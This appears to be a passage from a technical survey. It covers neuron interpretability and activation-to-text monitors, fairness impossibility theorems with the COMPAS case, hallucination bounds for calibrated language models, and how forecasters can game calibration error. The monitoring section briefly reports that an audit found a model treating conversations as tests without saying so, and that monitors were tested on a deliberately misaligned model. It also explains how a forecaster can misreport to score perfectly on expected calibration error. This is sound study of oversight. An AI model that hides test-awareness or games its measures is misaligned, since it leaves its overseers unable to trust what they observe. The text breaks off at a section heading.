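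A plausible label for a neuron may be inaccurate. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, therefore tested written descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. A second AI model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also deleted neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The repair test is the most relevant to causal abstraction because it checks a description by intervening on the network.

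None of this contradicts the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, which concerns unrestricted maps. But it makes the restricted side of the dilemma more attractive, because using neurons directly leaves no flexible map that could do the computation itself. Some evidence suggests that neurons can be enough to trace how a model reaches an output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for untangling concepts. However, maps that used neurons directly generally did worst in the list-comparison experiment. The results of Méloux and colleagues also still apply, because understanding each neuron doesn't by itself determine which algorithm the neurons jointly carry out.

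There are also many neurons to understand. Tigges and colleagues found that deleting the weakest 92% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Reading a ten-second description of each of the 286,000 would take 33 days without a break. Being able to understand individual neurons doesn't remove the limits on how short a faithful explanation can be.

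### Monitors that translate activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate misbehaviour and the concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

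These decisions about research priorities are not evidence for or against the theorem. A team could abandon full explanation because it is slow and expensive, even if there were a unique correct algorithm to find.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to monitors that produce text either, because a sentence about a model's internal activity usually doesn't claim that the model implements a particular algorithm. But a powerful translator raises a similar worry. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

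The resulting descriptions can mention a user's occupation when the conversation hints at it. This information may be present in the hidden state without affecting the answer, like the unused gender neuron. The translator is also a capable language model, so it might make inferences that the monitored model never made. Some other tools limit this risk by keeping the translation simple. For example, the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) reads out concepts using a single linear map at each layer.

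Researchers can test a monitor on cases where they know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model deliberately trained to be misaligned, and AI agents with access to the descriptions investigated it better than the baselines did. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed signs that the model took some conversations to be tests without saying so, which the researchers corroborated with other methods. But Lindsey says that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

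Testing on known cases also shows whether a more interpretable monitor works better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an overseer who has such examples should probably start with a classifier.

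## Why can no risk score be fair by every measure at once?

A risk score can't be fair by every common measure if two groups have different base rates and the score makes mistakes. Suppose a score of 30% means the same thing in both groups. Then harmless people score higher on average in the group with the higher base rate, or harmful people score lower on average in the group with the lower base rate, or both.

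Unlike the theorems about attributions and alignment maps, this conflict doesn't depend on which models or maps one allows. It follows from arithmetic on scores and outcomes, so it affects neural networks, one-page rules and human judges alike. Its size depends on how far apart the base rates are and how accurate the score is, both of which an overseer can measure.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants in Broward County, Florida, did over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often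 as white defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar shares of Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended, and that the rating was therefore equally reliable for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the Broward County data and found that ProPublica and Northpointe both had their facts right. Among the 6,150 defendants analyzed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool as inaccurate as COMPAS could not have met both organizations' standards of fairness.

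### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative also have the same average score in both groups.

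The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positives and x the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

py + (1 − p)x = p

which we can rearrange as

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If both groups have the same x and the same y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − y = 0. Then y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

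Suppose 50% of a lender's new customers default and 20% of its existing customers do. The score is calibrated in both groups, and defaulters in each group have an average score of 60%. By the equation, new customers who repay have an average score of 40%, four times the 10% average for existing customers who repay.

A more accurate model shrinks the gap. If defaulters' scores averaged 90% in both groups, reliable customers' scores would average 10% and 2.5%. The ratio is still four to one, but the difference falls from 30 percentage points to 7.5. Giving the model access to group membership doesn't remove the conflict, because the proof assumes nothing about what information the score uses.

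### Chouldechova's identity

ProPublica's complaint was about ratings of "high risk", so it concerned error rates instead of average scores. Suppose a tool flags some cases and not others. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are positive, which is what Northpointe wanted to be equal. Chouldechova shows that

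FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

To see why, take N cases, of which pN are positive. The tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N negatives gives the formula.

With a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A group with a base rate of 0.5 has an FPR of 20%, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 has an FPR of 5%. Changing the model or training method can't change these FPRs if the PPV and TPR stay the same.

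For COMPAS, p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and TPR had been the same for both groups, the FPR for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

Chouldechova also calculates how much extra punishment the gap in false-positive rates causes when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty. If the rating adds two years to a sentence and the false-positive rates are 20% and 5%, then among people who would not have reoffended, those in the group with the higher base rate serve an average of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 years longer, or nearly four months.

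### A monitor for two kinds of task

These papers are about people, but the identity also holds for a monitor that flags an AI agent's harmful actions. Suppose an overseer tests such a monitor on 1,000 actions from software tasks and 1,000 from customer-service tasks, and harmful actions are more common in the software tasks.

| | Software | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 500 | 200 |
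| Harmful actions flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Harmless actions | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80% | 80% |

An alarm is equally likely to be correct in both domains, but the monitor flags harmless actions four times as often in software as in customer service. If it instead flagged 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones in both domains, 94% of software alarms would be correct but only 80% of customer-service alarms.

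Task domains don't need fair treatment the way people do, so the choice of measure here depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person investigates each alarm, it helps for alarms to be equally reliable across domains, because the reviewer can then treat them all alike. If an alarm automatically blocks the action, the false-positive rate matters more, because it determines how often users lose legitimate work.

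Harmful actions should be much rarer outside a test. With base rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, and the same PPV and TPR as in the table, the false-positive rates are 0.02% and 0.002%. The first is still ten times the second, but hardly any users would notice false positives at either rate.

### Accepting small gaps

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that their three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How nearly depends on how large a violation of the conditions one tolerates, and tolerances that many practitioners would accept allow considerable departures from equal base rates and perfect prediction.

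If two groups have base rates of 30% and 40%, a PPV of 70% and a TPR of 75% in both groups give false-positive rates of 14% and 21%. Raising the PPV to 75% and lowering the TPR to 70% in the group with the higher base rate reduces its false-positive rate to 16%. None of the three measures then differs between the groups by more than 5 points.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) studied such tolerances systematically in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They found that with a 5% margin, solutions existed when groups' base rates differed by up to 10 percentage points, and in some cases up to 20. They then searched five real datasets, including Taiwanese loans and Ukrainian exam results, for a set of people to select that would keep false-positive rates, false-negative rates and PPV close across groups without lowering overall PPV. Only three of the 32 combinations of a prediction task and an attribute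 such as sex or race had no such set of any size.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the search chose whom to select using the true outcomes, which a lender doesn't know when deciding on a loan. It shows that a fair selection is mathematically possible, but not that anyone can train a model to make it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is an open problem.

A fixed tolerance can also be too lax when errors are rare. The monitor with false-positive rates of 0.02% and 0.002% would still meet a 5-point tolerance if one rate rose to 4%, which could make the monitor unusable.

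*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the scores of a trained model. The method sorts the scores into bins, then moves some people to nearby bins, with different probabilities for each group. An optimiser searches for the smallest changes that bring three differences between the groups within chosen limits: how scores are distributed overall, how they are distributed among people with the same outcome, and how often people with the same score have the predicted outcome. Each difference is measured in the bin where it is largest.

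In one test, the first gap fell from 2.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the second from 3.3 to 1.4. The model's accuracy barely changed, with the chance that a random positive scored higher than a random negative going from 83.2% to 83.1%. The method made little progress on the third gap, the difference in what a score means, which is the measure closest to calibration. That gap rose from 14.7 to 15.5 points in this test and fell from 10.9 to 9.9 in another. Hsu and colleagues used random forests, whose scores are often poorly calibrated, so they suggest calibrating the model first.

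The method also requires knowing each person's group. Two applicants with the same original score can get different final scores because they belong to different groups, which may be illegal in lending and would be hard to explain to either of them.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

An overseer who insists on calibration can still require one kind of error to be equal across groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this and why the result is unattractive. Pleiss and colleagues measure false positives by the average score of people who turn out negative, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their theorem.

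Suppose the lender's new and existing customers still have base rates of 50% and 20%, but the scores of reliable customers now average 15% for new customers and 10% for existing ones. The lender can't improve its predictions for new customers, so it can equalise these averages only by making its predictions for existing customers worse. It picks some existing customers at random and gives them all a score of 20%, their group's base rate, which preserves calibration. Doing this for the whole group would raise the average score of reliable existing customers from 10% to 20%, so doing it for half the group raises the average to 15%.

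The lender has now discarded its information on half of its existing customers. Before this, the average risk score of defaulters was 85% among new customers and 60% among existing ones. The average for existing defaulters has now fallen to 40%, so equalising one kind of error has made the other more unequal.

Sometimes even this is impossible. If reliable new customers averaged 40%, no calibrated score could match that for existing customers, because giving them all 20% is as bad as a calibrated score can get. Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS, where equalising false positives would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same score.

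"On Fairness and Calibration" proves that no calibrated method can equalise a chosen measure of error between groups with fewer mistakes than the paper's own method, unless someone finds better predictions for the group with the higher error. It also proves that a calibrated score can equalise two different kinds of error only if its predictions are perfect. In the paper's experiments on predicting heart disease, a weighted sum of both errors was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older adults, so equalising it took little accuracy away. In predicting income, equalising false negatives between men and women was feasible but widened the gap in false positives. The paper recommends choosing either calibration or equal error rates and, where possible, collecting better data on the group the model predicts worst, which is the only remedy here that doesn't make anyone's score less accurate.

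### The Pokémon theorem

A lender cannot settle the matter by adding more fairness tests. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that passing a finite list of tests never certifies that a model treats two groups alike in every respect.

For example, suppose everyone in one group has a risk score of 30%, while half of another group score 10% and half score 50%. Both groups average 30%, so they pass a test for equal average scores. But if the lender refuses everyone above 40%, it refuses half of the second group and nobody in the first. Adding a test for equal refusal rates at the 40% cutoff would catch this, but other groups could pass both tests and still have different refusal rates at a 35% cutoff.

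In the general proof, each test compares the two groups' averages of some function of the data, such as income or "score above 40%". The difference between the groups' data is a vector δ in an infinite-dimensional space, and each test is a direction v in that space. The groups pass a test if v is perpendicular to δ. A nonzero δ isn't perpendicular to itself, so if the groups' data differ at all, they fail the test in the direction of δ, however many other tests they pass.

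This theorem does not require the groups' base rates to differ, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, including differences that affect nobody. Matsui Smola and Smola say that whether a difference matters depends on the application, and that finitely many tests are enough if the data can take only finitely many values. For example, a lender who cares only about yes-or-no decisions and defaults can describe each group completely with its base rate, TPR and FPR.

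Adding tests helps. The best tests are the directions in which the combined data of both groups vary most. The largest difference that m of these tests can miss shrinks as a power of m, at a rate that depends on the data. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two tests, but these were the mathematically best tests rather than those on a typical checklist.

Matsui Smola and Smola also quantify the conflict between equal error rates and equal approval rates. The share of a group that a tool flags is FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their flagged shares is the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the gap is 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 percentage points. A designer can reduce this gap by letting the error rates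 differ between groups, but the gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR can't be below 22.5 points unless the tool becomes less informative.

### Simple models and equity

Replacing a complicated model with a one-page rule makes a completely faithful explanation possible, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simple rules reduce fairness as well as accuracy. People often expect such a rule to make decisions fairer, since anyone can inspect it.

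In this model, a person's true quality depends on their features and not on their group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high quality. A simple rule uses only some of the features and gives everyone who matches on those the same score, which is their average quality. Short decision trees and models restricted to a few variables work this way.

Suppose 600 loan applicants have the same income, and half of them belong to a disadvantaged group. In both groups, 90% of applicants with savings repay, and 60% of those without savings do. In the advantaged group, 200 of 300 applicants have savings, compared with 100 of 300 in the disadvantaged group. A rule that uses only income gives all 600 the same score of 75%.

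Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simple rule, a more complicated one is both more accurate and more favourable to the disadvantaged group. Here, the lender could lend first to the 100 disadvantaged applicants with savings and choose at random among the rest. If it makes 300 loans, the repayment rate rises from 75% to 78%, and the disadvantaged group's share of loans rises from 50% to 60%.

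They also prove that a simple rule gives the lender a reason to discriminate. A lender who knows about savings gains nothing by knowing an applicant's group, but one who knows only income can predict better by scoring the advantaged group at 80% and the disadvantaged group at 70%, which penalises disadvantaged applicants who have savings. Something similar seems to have happened when some US jurisdictions barred employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants grew after these bans.

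The first result doesn't imply that the most accurate model is fairer than the simple one. If the lender ranked applicants by savings and made 300 loans, 90% would be repaid, but the disadvantaged group's share would fall to a third. The rule that improves both accuracy and fairness does so by treating savers differently depending on their group, which may be unlawful. The theorem also assumes that every ignored feature matters and that the disadvantaged group is less common at every higher level of quality. A simple rule can still be worth using when inspection would catch worse problems, but a lender shouldn't assume that it is fair.

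### Should error rates be equal at all?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the impossibility theorems mostly reveal conflicts between flawed definitions of fairness. They consider equal error rates a poor target. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to the same threshold.

The paper's main argument is that error rates depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group, while fair treatment depends on what happens at the threshold. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, courts should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates is then to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above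 31%. (The paper assigns these thresholds to the opposite groups, which contradicts its own conclusion that the threshold would be too strict for white defendants.) Courts would detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with a higher risk. If most victims live in the offender's own community, Black communities would then suffer more crime.

False-positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose courts detain 100 of the 500 people in a group who would not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 20%. If police start arresting another 500 harmless people from the group for minor drug offences and courts release them all, the rate falls to 10%, though the group is worse off. Making predictions less accurate can also lower the rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false-positive rates in the Broward County data by blurring the risk estimates for Black defendants until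 they were barely better than chance.

They also criticize calibration. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Leaving out group membership can also cause harm. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignored sex would be too harsh on women.

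The case for a single threshold is strong when the risk estimates are accurate and a mistake does about the same harm whoever it affects. In criminal justice, both conditions are doubtful. Courts observe arrests rather than crimes, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. Lenders have a more reliable outcome to predict because they can see who repays, though only among the people they lend to.

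A gap in error rates between groups is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a target. It can come from a difference in base rates, but also from a biased outcome measure, missing features or a stricter threshold for one group. The gap is easy to measure from decisions and outcomes, without SHAP rankings that can flip when the model is retrained.

Which error to look at first depends on how the score is used. If a high score leads to detention or refusal, the main concern is people who are wrongly flagged. Some US courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so the greater worry is that the score will miss people who need that help.

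## Must a calibrated language model state falsehoods?

A language model that reproduces the statistics of its training text must state some falsehoods, even if everything in that text is true. A system can avoid them by answering "I don't know" to some questions. This result depends on a special sense of calibration, different from the one used for risk scores and stated confidence.

Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for plausible falsehoods that a language model states. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

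### Calibration of a text generator

A model that writes text doesn't attach a score to each statement, but it does have some probability of producing each one. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define calibration for these probabilities. Put all the statements that the model produces with the same probability into one group, B. The model is calibrated if, for every statement y in every group,

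g(y) = p(B) / |B|

where g(y) is the model's probability of producing y, p(B) is how often the source of the training text produces statements from the group, and |B| is the number of statements in it. For example, if a source produces one statement 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a model that produces each half the time is calibrated. So is a model that copies the 60% and 40% exactly.

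Stated confidence is different. Asked for a birthday it has never encountered, a chatbot could reply that its best guess is 7 March, with a probability of 1 in 365. The date is probably wrong, but the stated confidence is right, and nothing in Kalai and Vempala's theorem rules out such replies. (Whether a measure of calibration also rewards honest reports is a separate problem.)

### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

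The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Sums aren't arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for adding. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal training data, in which each document is sampled independently from the source, contains at most one fact, and contains no falsehoods.

Suppose 20% of the source's future statements about lunches will be facts that the training text doesn't contain. A calibrated model has to produce unseen statements about as often as the source does, so about 20% of its statements about lunches will also be unseen. Nearly all of these will be false, because the training text doesn't indicate which unseen statements are true, and far more of the possible ones are false than true.

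Calibration directly implies the 20% figure for a group that contains only unseen statements, because the model and the source give the group the same total probability. For groups that mix seen and unseen statements, Kalai and Vempala prove that averaging can shift only a little probability away from the unseen ones.

Nobody can observe the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. Remove one training statement at random. Its fact is then missing from the rest of the text only if it appeared exactly once. The share of training statements whose fact appears once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next statement will be new. With 99% probability,

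hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents.

For example, suppose a model trains on a million statements about lunches, 200,000 of which state a fact that appears nowhere else in the training text. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. At least 19% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements about lunches are then false. A model that only repeats its training statements is never wrong, but because it doesn't produce the missing 20%, its miscalibration is about 20 percentage points, which lowers the bound to zero.

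The formula assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This isn't quite right for lunches, since a record that Alexa ate a tuna sandwich makes it unlikely that she had soup. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows for such differences, with larger corrections.

The bound cannot be raised much for calibrated models in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that picks a random training fact 80% of the time and a random unseen statement 20% of the time. It is almost perfectly calibrated and wrong at most 20% of the time, though it would be useless as a language model.

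The theorem accounts for only some hallucinations. It does not explain why models invented references, because most books and articles are mentioned many times in a large body of text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles. They also see no clear statistical reason for errors about a document supplied to the model, because the output can be checked against the document. The theorem therefore does not rule out giving a lender an accurate summary of a loan application.

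### Recognising valid statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and use this to extend the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

Consider a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the source and half are errors picked at random. We can use a language model to sort them. If E is the set of possible errors, we accept a statement when the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Then

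generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements. The miscalibration δ is the difference between how often the model and the source produce statements that we accept.

This follows from the two kinds of sorting mistake. If we accept a tenth of all possible errors, those errors make up more than a tenth of the model's output, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If we reject valid statements that make up a fifth of the source's output, statements we reject also make up about a fifth of a calibrated model's output. The valid statements among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest of that fifth must be errors. The tenth and the fifth add up to twice the sorting error, because each half of the test contributes half its error rate to the total.

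In the lunch example, the best strategy is to reject every unseen statement. This misjudges 20% of the valid half and none of the other half, so the sorting error is 10%. Doubling this gives 20% again.

For birthdays, the newer theorem is much more useful than the original. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the original theorem's correction is 300/364, or over 80 percentage points, which makes its bound uninformative. The newer theorem reduces this term to 2/364. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear once, it implies that a calibrated model is wrong at least 19% of the time.

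The sorting argument also covers errors that a better model would avoid. A model that predicts each word from the previous two can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the answer depends on a pronoun earlier in the sentence. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid this error, but even a better model can't learn a birthday that isn't in its training data.

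### Why the bound applies to base models

A base model is trained only to predict text, before any further training turns it into an assistant. Its δ should be small, because learning to predict text tends to correct the kind of miscalibration that δ measures. Suppose a model produces a group of statements 30% of the time, but they make up only 20% of the text. Scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

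OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit this account. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made them less so. This evidence is indirect, though, because calibration on multiple-choice questions isn't the same as calibration of generated text.

A calibrated base model can't avoid stating falsehoods by outputting "I don't know" instead. It can output that phrase only about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday.

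Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, and describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. It is poorly calibrated as a text generator, but an overseer has no reason to care about that.

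### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration doesn't help a model avoid falsehoods if it still makes up statements about arbitrary facts. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data.

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the training data contain no falsehoods, so every hallucination is an innovation, meaning a statement not seen in training. Almost every innovation is also a hallucination if few unseen statements are true. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and U the set of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that can produce at least one unseen statement therefore has a positive hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. On average, at least a fraction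 1 − K/|U| of its unseen output is false. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, a model that innovates 5% of the time will on average hallucinate almost 5% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

More training data doesn't change this relationship, although a model with more data may have less need to innovate. Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the share of missing facts, but they divide that share by K + 1. With a million facts and 20% missing, the bound guarantees a hallucination rate of only about 0.00002%, and less after subtracting the other corrections.

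The result depends on an unusual definition of truth, in which a fact is anything the source could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. A correct sum that nobody has written down would count as one too, which is why the result makes sense only for arbitrary facts.

Their experiment also used models much simpler than modern language models. They trained these models, which predict each word from the previous few, on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely tracked the innovation rate. But such models often produce nonsense when they depart from their training data, and the judges didn't check whether the outputs were true.

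### Making "I don't know" pay

Assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Letting a model search for information doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess might still earn a point when the search fails.

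Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give zero for "I don't know", and state the threshold t in the instructions. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
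|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match its penalty to real harm, which varies with the use. A lender can match them for its own use. If a false claim about an applicant's employer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the lender should set t at 90%. The rule reveals less than the Brier score, since an answer shows only that the system's confidence is above t. It also depends on the system gaining nothing else by answering, a condition not met by an agent that needs high confidence to get its actions approved.

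Stating the threshold makes a model easier to audit. The same model can answer more questions at a 50% threshold than at 90%, and an auditor can check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises. If the penalty for errors is hidden, the developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, because no single level of caution is best for every penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want such penalties in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) took a step in this direction in October 2026, when it gave accuracy on factual questions 10% of the weight in its main index of model ability and avoiding hallucination another 5%.

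### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by its total number of wrong, partial and missing answers. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

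These figures don't test the theorem. The models are assistants rather than base models, and many of the questions may concern facts that appear often in the training text. Outsiders also can't calculate the share of facts seen once, because they don't have the training data. The figures do show that the frequency of facts in the world's text doesn't determine how often an assistant guesses, which fits the argument that the bound can stop applying to a model after further training.

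The rate also differs from the share of answers that are false, because it divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines the other 10. Its rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, its rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, though it has stated no new falsehoods.

The benchmark's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is more useful for measuring what a model loses by abstaining. This is the t/(1 − t) rule with t at 50%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its split below follows from that score and its hallucination rate, and the split for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 follows from its accuracy of 68% and net score of 46.

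| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Unanswered or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

Carbon made far fewer errors but left more than a third of the questions without a full answer. If neither model changed its behaviour, Carbon would be the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. Argon guessed even less, but its net score was no higher than 46. It can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly, so it left about half or more without a full answer.

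When a model abstains, it gives up the answers it would have guessed correctly. That is one answer in 365 for birthdays it has never encountered, but it could be half for questions with two plausible answers. A newer model can still guess less and get more answers right, possibly because it has learned more facts. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

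## Can a measure of calibration also reward truthful reports?

A measure of calibration can ensure that misreporting never improves a forecaster's score if the forecaster has to make every forecast before seeing any outcome. If outcomes arrive between forecasts, every useful measure sometimes rewards a misreport, though a well-designed one keeps that reward negligible.

Misreporting here means knowing the true probability and stating a different one. This can improve a forecaster's measured calibration because calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so the forecaster can use one forecast to offset bad luck on others.

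### Expected calibration error and how to game it

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the forecasts by reported probability, compares each report with the share of its group that turned out positive, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (nᵣ / T) × |fᵣ − r|

where T is the number of forecasts, nᵣ is how many of them reported probability r, and fᵣ is the fraction of those that turned out positive.

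*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) shows how to game ECE with an example. A forecaster predicts 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that certainly won't happen, then 100 events that certainly will. The forecaster knows all this and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The truthful reports are 50%, 0% and 100%. If 54 of the flips come up heads, the truthful forecaster's ECE is 100/300 × 0.04, or 1.3 percentage points. This is also about the average over many repetitions.

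A strategic forecaster also reports 50% for the flips, then reports 50% for the first eight events of the second block, even though those events can't happen. That makes 108 reports of 50%, of which exactly 54 turned out positive. The other reports are all 0% or 100% and correct, so the ECE is zero. If fewer than half of the flips had come up heads, the forecaster would have used events from the third block instead. There are always enough of these events, so this strategy gets a perfect score every time.

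The eight misreports make the forecasts worse, as the Brier score shows by rising from 0.083 to 0.090.

### Truthful, complete and sound

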